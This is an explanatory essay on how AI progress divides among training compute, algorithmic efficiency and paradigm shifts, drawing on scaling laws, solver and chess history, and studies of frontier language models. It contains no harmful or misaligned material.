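# What drives AI progress over decades: compute, better algorithms within deep learning, or new paradigms

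## The three drivers and how progress is divided among them

Three things drive growth in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Developers use more computing power, or compute, for each new system. Researchers find methods that achieve more with the same compute. At long intervals, the field also abandons one approach for another, as in the 2010s, when deep learning replaced most earlier techniques for recognising images and speech. Forecasters care how much each driver contributes because each has its own constraints. More compute requires chips, electricity and money; better methods require researchers and room to experiment; and nobody can reliably predict when a change of approach will come.

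### Deep learning and the stages of training

Deep learning is the approach behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. It uses artificial neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many layers of simple operations. Millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine what each layer does to its input. Training sets these parameters automatically. The training procedure gives the network an example, measures the error in the output, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced that error, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

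The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is the architecture, or arrangement of layers, inside most language models. It receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its central operation, attention, updates the numbers that represent each token with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before the transformer, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed record of what came earlier. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits chips that perform thousands of operations in parallel.

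Pre-training is the first large training run, which adjusts a model's parameters to predict each next token in vast amounts of text. The model's loss is its average prediction error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. For language models, the error at each token is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the right token.

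Post-training covers all training after the initial training. Developers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Some use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. This is the main technique behind reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps consume inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses when it answers. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, though more compute for the initial training still helps.

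Laboratories also use a lot of computing power to test research ideas before they commit to a full training run. This experiment compute is not part of the finished model's training compute.

### Three sizes of change

Changes in method vary enormously in size. The smallest are tweaks to the training recipe, such as cleaner text or a different ratio of data to parameters, but even these can matter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes Chinchilla, a language model trained with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

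A larger change replaces the architecture or adds a training method but stays within deep learning. Examples include the move from LSTMs to transformers and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, since the system is still a trained neural network. A new paradigm, in the strict sense, would replace deep learning, much as deep learning replaced systems built on hand-written rules and hand-designed features.

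Authors divide these drivers differently. Writers in the industry often call reasoning models a new paradigm, because they improve with more inference compute as well as with more training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the milder phrase "new pathway" and leaves reasoning models out of its tally of past gains. An essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, groups the transformer and reasoning models under "software progress", which includes better data as well as better algorithms. If reasoning models count as a paradigm, paradigm changes are recent and fairly frequent, but on the strict definition there has been none since deep learning took over.

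### The scaling law

The effect of compute on loss is unusually regular. Over a wide range, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute, model size or data grow, and a formula that researchers fit to such a curve is a scaling law. For compute the basic form is:

loss = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The term A·C^(−a) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can lower. The positive constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

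*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fits the training runs behind the Chinchilla study and finds that reducible loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.178. At that rate, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.178), or about 66 per cent, of the reducible loss, and halving the loss takes about 49 times the compute. Another fitting method on the same data gives an exponent of 0.16, in which case ten times the compute leaves 69 per cent.

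The figure of 0.178 follows from how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph in order to repeat one of the original study's estimates. They found that the study's own constants fitted these data poorly, and their new fit gave this formula:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

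N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and training compute is roughly 6·N·D. If developers always choose the split between N and D that minimises the loss, both fractions shrink at the same rate as compute grows. The exponent for that rate is the product of the exponents of N and D divided by their sum, which is 0.178. With these constants, the lowest attainable loss is about 2.14 at 10^22 FLOP and about 2.03 at 10^23 FLOP. The drop looks small because the irreducible loss of 1.82 does not change.

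Such formulas have predicted well in practice. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy by fitting a formula with an irreducible term to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental settings produce different slopes. Gundlach and colleagues, using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, measured an exponent of 0.093, which means that a tenfold rise in compute leaves 81 per cent of the reducible loss. The fitting procedure also affects the exponents. When Barkeshli and colleagues dropped E from the formula for one family of models, the estimated exponent for model size fell by nearly half.

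### Compute as a common unit

Test scores and losses are awkward units for comparing drivers, because ten extra percentage points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge test may represent very different advances. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts improvements into training compute. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the estimated factor by which training compute would have to rise for the old method to perform as well as the new method does with the original amount. If the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

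Compute-equivalent gain was devised for post-training techniques, but it applies equally to a new architecture or a cleaner dataset. It is closely tied to algorithmic efficiency, where a more efficient method needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 needs a fifth of the compute to reach the same performance.

Effective compute combines the two drivers by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a chosen reference method. For a method with compute-equivalent gain g, g·C replaces C in the scaling law. In an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, a model with twice the training compute, and with algorithms that halve the compute needed for the same performance, has four times the effective compute.

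This works neatly only if g is the same at every scale, so that a better method shifts the whole curve of performance against compute sideways. Some methods make the curve steeper instead. These improvements are called scale-dependent because their compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute used, so no single number describes them. It is also hard to tell when two very different models perform equally well. METR points out that error in predicting text misses what post-training adds, and its survey of forecasters instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value. Distillation distorts the estimates further. Epoch AI observes that researchers usually count the small model's compute but not that of the larger model that produced its training data, which makes the small model look extraordinarily efficient.

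### Dividing a gain between drivers

Suppose training compute for leading models grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, round numbers not far from published estimates. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15 times. Researchers divide this growth between the two using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of 3 is 1.10, for a total of 2.71. Compute's share is 1.61/2.71, or about 59 per cent, and efficiency's is about 41 per cent.

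The logarithmic shares are the same whichever increase is counted first, but shares calculated by subtraction depend on the order. If the fivefold rise in compute comes first, effective compute goes from 1 to 5, and the threefold rise in efficiency then takes it from 5 to 15, so compute accounts for 4 of the 14 units gained. If efficiency comes first, effective compute goes from 1 to 3 and then from 3 to 15, so compute accounts for 12 of the 14. Logarithmic shares also suit the scaling law, in which every doubling of effective compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss.

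*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this arithmetic to 2014 to 2023. It estimates that compute grew around a millionfold and efficiency around 22,000-fold, so compute accounts for 58 per cent of the progress. The efficiency figure includes better training data, because the method could not separate better data from better use of data.

### Shares of past gains and what would have happened otherwise

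Logarithmic shares divide the growth that occurred among the drivers that were present. People often read them as the share of progress that would have been lost if one driver had stayed constant, which is a different quantity. In the example of 5× and 3×, the two happen to be equal. Without the growth in compute, effective compute would have risen 3 times instead of 15 times, a loss of 59 per cent in logarithms, which is exactly compute's share.

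The agreement ends when one driver's effect depends on the other. Suppose an old method and a new one perform equally well at the starting level of compute, but the new method's advantage grows with the square root of compute, so it is 10 times as efficient at 100 times the compute. Developers then raise compute 100-fold and adopt the new method. The table gives effective compute in units of the old method.

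| | Starting compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 100 |
| New method | 1 | 1,000 |

Effective compute has grown 1,000-fold. The usual accounting attributes a factor of 100 to compute and a factor of 10 to a new method, or two-thirds and one-third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Without the new method, effective compute would have grown only 100-fold, a loss of one-third on that scale. Without the extra compute, it would not have grown, because the new method has no advantage at the starting scale. All of the growth therefore depended on compute, although its share in the accounting is 67 per cent. The two losses add up to 133 per cent because part of the growth required both drivers together.

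Some researchers split that joint part using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each driver's contribution over every order in which the drivers could be added. Here compute contributes two-thirds of the logarithmic growth if it is added first and all of it if it is added second, so its Shapley share is 83 per cent. Ho and colleagues applied this method to improvements in text prediction and attributed between 60 and 95 per cent of the gains to compute. The method is a reasonable way to share credit, but it does not estimate what would have happened if either driver had been missing.

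The choice of reference method changes the shares too. In units of the new method, the imagined developers went from 1 to 100 through compute alone, with no contribution from efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect in a more realistic example, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows every year. In these models, only part of the network is active for each token. Their measured efficiency gain rises by about 63 per cent a year when the reference is LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when the reference is ordinary transformers.

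Their experiments suggest that the interaction in the table occurs in practice. A modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at an easy loss target, and 29 times as efficient at a harder target that required more compute. They extrapolate that switching from an LSTM to an early form of the transformer gives a gain of 352 times at 2023 compute levels, but this estimate should be treated with caution because it reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM they trained. Improvements can also overlap instead of reinforcing one another. They ran ablations, experiments that remove one component of a method to measure its contribution. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured combined gain was 7.9 times.

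The transformer's historical contribution is difficult to measure. Ho and colleagues estimated that its gain was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all algorithmic gains over nine years. They add that the estimate could be too low if the architecture also made it possible to use much larger amounts of compute productively, in which case some of the growth credited to compute depended on the transformer. Epoch AI notes that we cannot tell from data on existing models how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. We also cannot tell from such data what researchers would have found if nobody had invented the transformer, and a substitute might have provided part of the same gain.

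This way of dividing progress suits new paradigms least. Calculating the compute-equivalent gain requires an estimate of how much compute the old method would need to match the new one, and for some abilities there may be no such amount. In that case the ratio has no finite value and the logarithmic share is undefined. Even where the calculation is possible, an approach that only matches its predecessor at first and outperforms it only with scale will receive little credit. In the table, the new method gets either a third of the growth or none of it, depending on the reference, although effective compute would have ended at a tenth of its actual level without that method.

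## Compute and algorithms in older fields: chess, Go and mathematical solvers

Computer chess has a record of more than sixty years, and software for planning and scheduling problems has one of more than thirty, while language models have no comparable record. In these older fields, researchers can also run old programs on new machines, and new programs on old machines, to measure the effects of compute and algorithms separately. This experiment is difficult at the scale of a frontier language model.

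### Compute and performance in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the base-10 logarithm of computing power, so the slope is the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in compute. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

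| Field | Observations | Gain with ten times the compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 0.88 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 0.49 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 for each range | error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 0.73 to 0.94 |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 0.87 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 0.85 |

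Elo is a rating scale for players, on which a 242-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 80 per cent. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019, and the Go data start in 1990. The samples for protein folding and oil are weak. Only five of about 200 protein-folding papers contained enough information to estimate the compute. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were too few or looked unreliable, leaving only BP. The BP figure also describes only the variation left after they removed a downward trend, which they attribute to the exhaustion of easy drilling sites.

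In every field, steady gains required exponential growth in compute. Chess programs gained about 38 Elo points a year while their computing power grew by 38 per cent a year. In games, this is because each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must consider. If each player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means considering a million. In weather models, doubling the resolution takes about eight times the computation.

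How straight the line looks depends partly on how performance is measured. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, the form that describes the loss of language models, and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. In most of the fields, these curves fit about as well as the straight line, so the data don't firmly establish which form is right. With either form, each further gain requires multiplying compute again.

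The headline estimate that computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the gains includes much of what algorithms contributed, because both improved over the same years and the regression contains only compute. If each had added exactly 20 Elo points every year, compute would "explain" 100 per cent of the variation, and its estimated effect would be twice the true one. Thompson and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that their figure implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra compute. They defend a causal reading with engineering tests, such as when US government forecasters let a model run for longer than the schedule allows and check whether the forecast improves. These tests show that compute helps, but not how much of the historical gain would have occurred with the old algorithms.

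The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points. By this rough estimate, the historical growth in compute would have added 28 points a year, or about three-quarters of the actual gain, whereas the fitted slope implies nine-tenths. Even the lower figure may overstate hardware's contribution, because the study measures chess compute in positions examined per second, which more efficient code also increases. Thompson and colleagues also cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 100 MHz computer from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level several years later with vastly more hardware.

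### Six domains of algorithms

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked for improvement that hardware could not account for. The domains were logical satisfiability, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She estimated that, overall, gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware.

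The evidence behind this range is uneven. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and noisy estimates were consistent with hardware providing half of that. Go programs had gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades, with hardware again accounting for perhaps half. Some physics simulations showed a similar split, but those estimates came from a report that argued for more spending on simulation. The size of the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the processor time used for each record had also risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress was due to hardware. In machine learning, she found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy and did not estimate hardware's share. Most of the progress in deep learning came after her survey.

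Her chess and Go sources include experiments that held the algorithm constant. In the 1970s, versions of the chess program Belle with different search depths played one another. Each extra level of depth, which requires roughly six times the speed, added about 200 Elo points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger programs. Go programs also gained less from each successive doubling of compute. The historical record for chess, by contrast, follows a nearly straight line far beyond 2,000 points. One plausible explanation is that better algorithms kept the additional hardware useful.

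### Old and new solvers compared

Mathematical solvers provide cleaner measurements. A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as cost, subject to linear constraints. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must also be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. This requirement makes the problem far harder.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured gains from hardware and algorithms separately. For hardware, they ran the same older code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor, which was about 20 times as fast. For algorithms, they ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the modern machine and compared the fastest from each generation on each problem. The newer solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear programs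 and about 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs. Multiplying by the hardware speedup gives a total speedup of about 180 times for linear programs and about 1,000 times for mixed-integer programs.

Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, had also reported roughly equal gains from hardware and algorithms in an earlier period. Koch and colleagues summarise him as saying that machines and linear programming algorithms each became about a thousand times faster between 1987 and 2001, so a model that once took a year to solve took less than 30 seconds. Grace cites more precise figures from a later Bixby lecture. The table converts the speedup factors into logarithmic shares.

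| Problem | Hardware factor | Algorithm factor | Algorithms' logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, before 2004 (Bixby) | 1,600 | 3,300 | 52% |
| Linear, about 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 20 | 9 | 42% |
| Mixed-integer, about 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 20 | 50 | 57% |

The factor of 50 covers only the problems that both generations could solve within a day. In the main benchmark set, no old solver solved 149 of the 240 problems, even on the modern machine, while the new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. No single factor can describe that change. Koch and colleagues show that the reported speedup could be anything from 37 to 8,125, depending on the time limit and the penalty for failure. Extra running time helped the old solvers little, as they solved only 14 more problems between two hours and a day. However, solver companies have tuned their recent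 products on these benchmarks, which may exaggerate the progress.

Most of the new techniques reduce the amount of searching. A mixed-integer solver divides a problem into subproblems and discards those that cannot contain the best answer. On one small benchmark problem, the old solver on the old machine examined 687,056 subproblems in 411 seconds, while the new solver on the modern machine examined 915 in 0.03 seconds. Faster hardware alone would have barely changed the number of subproblems the old solver examined.

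Research on satisfiability has compared the effects of compute and algorithms directly. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems they solved.

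| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 37 to 73 (average 53) | 71 to 93 (average 80) |
| New solvers | 77 to 106 (average 94) | 188 to 195 (average 191) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new one. The two combinations tie at 124 if each is credited with every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. The experiment counts solved problems, so it yields no speed-up factor to compare with the others. New hardware alone added 27 problems to the average and new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138. Some of the excess over their sum may reflect how difficulty happened to be distributed among the 200 problems. Some probably reflects a real dependence between solvers and hardware, since MapleSat19, the best solver on the 2019 computer, was the worst of the three new ones on the 1999 computer.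 Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware is part of the reason.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that compute matters most is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but the available compute looks roughly constant over one research project, so building human knowledge into a system seems the best way to improve it. Over a somewhat longer period, much more compute becomes available, and the methods that can use it, which Sutton groups into search and learning, overtake the handcrafted ones.

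He draws his examples from four fields. In chess, a program using deep search defeated Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that relied on expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later moved further away from such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

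People often cite the essay for stronger claims than Sutton makes in it. He accepts that human knowledge always helps in the short term, and that in principle using it need not conflict with using more computation. The search and learning methods he favours are themselves algorithms, and researchers had to find versions that work at scale. The neural networks he praises also rely on convolution, a human design idea that applies the same small filter across a whole image. Sutton does not estimate compute's share of progress or endorse any particular system as the right thing to scale, and he later criticised large language models.

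Mixed-integer solvers fit Sutton's argument poorly. According to Koch and colleagues, most of the new techniques exploit special structure in the problems or repair a weakness on one class of them. This hand-built expert knowledge contributed more than hardware did over two decades. A defender of Sutton could answer that the solvers still rest on search, and that his real target was the attempt to copy human thinking, not the use of mathematics. Koch and colleagues also report that each new idea helps a smaller subset of problems, which is a sign of the plateau Sutton predicts for handcrafted methods, though every release still brings significant gains. The solver record therefore counts against Sutton's strongest sentence, that leveraging computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run". It does not contradict his account of which approaches to AI prevailed, because these comparisons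 included no general learning method.

### Why the two rates are often similar

The similarity is looser in individual cases than in the averages. With the same 20-fold hardware gain, algorithms contributed a 9-fold gain in one class of problem and a 50-fold gain in another. Grace quotes a report that credits faster computers with a thousandfold gain in simulations of magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms with a ten-millionfold gain. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* recounts that in 2010 scientific advisers to the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. Grace warns, however, that people tend to write about the fields that improve fastest, and that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than others.

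Still, the gains from hardware and algorithms are within a factor of ten of each other often enough to need an explanation. This may be because faster computers make new algorithms worth using. Suppose an old method needs n² steps for a problem of size n, while a new one needs 1,000·n steps because it has a large overhead. A computer that can perform a million steps in the time available can solve problems of size 1,000 with either method, so the new one offers no advantage. A computer a thousand times as fast can use the new method on problems of size 1,000,000, where the old method would need a thousand times as many steps. Hardware and algorithms have then each contributed a factor of a thousand. The two factors are equal only because this example uses n² and n, but faster hardware raises the measured gain from any algorithm whose advantage grows with problem size.

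In 2008 researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that was unsuitable for the simplex method, the classic algorithm. Barrier methods, another family of algorithms, could handle it but needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had at the time. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days, and later software on a larger machine took 16.5 hours. In Go, an important advance of 2006 was Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many continuations of the game. It scales well with computing power, and in 2008 the program MoGo was using it on supercomputers.

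Compute may also help researchers find better algorithms. Solver developers test ideas by running them on hundreds of problems, and faster machines allow more tests. Compute and algorithms may also improve together because commercially valuable fields attract both better machines and more researchers. Under either explanation, a new algorithm need not depend on new hardware once found.

Running new programs on old machines helps to separate these explanations. On the 1999 computer, the satisfiability solvers of the 2010s solved 94 problems on average, against 53 for the old solvers. Much of the later knowledge would therefore have been useful in 1999, so the newer algorithms did not depend entirely on larger machines to be worthwhile. The modern chess program on 1994 hardware supports the same conclusion. But these experiments start with finished programs, so they cannot show whether the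 developers would have found the same methods without two decades of faster machines to test them on.

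## Training compute: its growth, its share of frontier gains and its limits

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026, last updated in November). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months. By comparison, the computing power behind chess programs grew by 38 per cent a year.

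### Chips, days and dollars

A run's training compute is the number of chips, multiplied by the speed they achieve and by the length of the run. The usual unit of AI computing capacity is the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Large runs might achieve 40 per cent of that speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that runs for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, therefore performs

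100,000 × (4×10^14) × (8.64×10^6) ≈ 3.5×10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor in training compute from 2018 onwards. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and training time by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The share of peak speed that developers achieve may also have risen slightly, but only 22 models have usable figures.

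The same growth in compute can be split into growth in spending and growth in the operations each dollar buys. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, and Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. Longer training runs account for part of the increase in spending, because developers pay for every extra day. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, which leaves growth of about 2.5 times a year in spending per day of training.

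| Component | Growth per year | Logarithmic share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per day of training | 2.5× | 55% |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 24% |
| Length of the run | 1.4× | 20% |

The split is approximate, since the three estimates cover different years. The 90 per cent confidence interval for overall growth in performance per dollar runs from 36 to 66 per cent a year. Performance per dollar has also grown unevenly. It rose by 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

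### Estimates for individual models

Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures are estimates of uneven quality. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, plus its later figure for Grok 4.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | High precision |
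| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | Not stated |

The compute for the largest known training run grew 24-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or 3.9 times a year, slightly slower than the longer-term trend.

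There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute used for the leading models of 2026. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the three most capable models on Epoch's index, but the largest training run Epoch knew of was still Grok 4's. The fivefold trend is therefore an extrapolation for the most recent period. A new flagship model also doesn't necessarily use a record amount of compute. OpenAI probably used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

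The hardware exists for a training run much larger than Grok 4's. If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about 5×10^27 FLOP. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could perform 4.7×10^27 FLOP in 90 days and repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days. It is not publicly known whether any developer has devoted a site of that size to one model.

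### Compute's share of frontier performance

The most direct attempt to measure what this growth bought is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They assembled 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they recorded the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, corrected for guessing. They left out reasoning models because their data did not include inference compute. They then fitted this equation:

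ln(score/(1 − score)) = constant + 0.79·log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 per cent. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures one company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title, and the remainder captures what is specific to a single model.

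Dividing an effect by the slope, 0.789, and raising 10 to the result gives the compute-equivalent gain. The effect for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 relative to the first, which ended in September 2023. Since 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, a given score took 7.5 times as much compute in the first period as in the last. The middle period already has an effect of 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress after mid-2024. Among the ten major developers alone, the same calculation gives a gain of only 2.2 times, and the underlying estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no gain.

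Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores and shared progress about 3 per cent. Developer effects explain 14 to 18 per cent in the headline estimate, and up to 34 per cent in some subsamples. The remaining variation, nearly half the total, is between individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

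The much larger figure for the frontier comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and broke each score into estimated contributions. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2's score and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent. The difference between the two models is easier to interpret. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 per cent and Llama 2 scored 30.2 per cent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the unexplained remainder subtracted 1.3. Compute alone thus accounts for more than the whole gain, and GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected for its supposed size.

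The problem may be the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4×10^27 FLOP, roughly 60 times Epoch AI's figure. They used estimates from the website LifeArchitect because they knew of no other source for large proprietary models. They also repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's figures, which made DeepSeek V3 the top model, at 10^25.8 FLOP. The formula 6·N·D gives that number if N is all 671 billion of the model's parameters and D is its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training compute was nearer 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

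The next table recalculates compute's part of the gain since Llama 2 70B with each figure, keeping the slope at 0.79.

| Top model | Assumed compute (FLOP) | Gain in log-odds | Part due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 4×10^27 (Mertens and colleagues) | 2.5 | 2.9 (115%) |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 1.5 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6×10^25 (Mertens and colleagues) | 1.8 | 1.5 (81%) |
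| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3×10^24 (active parameters only) | 1.8 | 0.5 (27%) |

A corrected dataset would also change the slope, so these percentages are rough. The second row is not an independent check, because Epoch AI appears to have inferred GPT-4.5's compute from its test scores. Still, the range is too wide to rely on the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Compute was probably the largest single contributor to the gains of the companies that spent the most, but DeepSeek seems to have come close to their scores mainly by other means.

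Technique matters more away from the frontier. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 per cent had been trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that score with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. If small developers are included, the reduction is about 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues credit shared progress and developer effects about equally. Part of the 50-fold reduction, though, probably arises because the count omits the compute used to train the larger model that Nvidia cut down and distilled to make Minitron 4B.

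Even with perfect compute figures, the regression could not settle how much methods matter at the frontier, because richer laboratories may also have better methods. It gives each company one fixed effect, so if a company's methods improve as its budget grows, part of the improvement shows up as an effect of compute. The problem is worst for the companies of most interest, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which contributed few models, nearly all of them large. The standard errors of their developer effects are almost as large as the effects. OpenAI's estimated effect is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.69.

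The equation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the slope change over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as it would if improvements depended on scale, but the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish the rise from no change. Most of the analysis also rests on one benchmark. In a repeat on difficult mathematics problems, compute's share at the frontier was slightly smaller, about 73 to 75 per cent, and the gain from shared progress rose to 11 times.

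### How long a training run can last

If compute contributes most to progress at the frontier, that progress depends on how long compute can keep growing. Longer training runs are likely to be the first source of that growth to run out.

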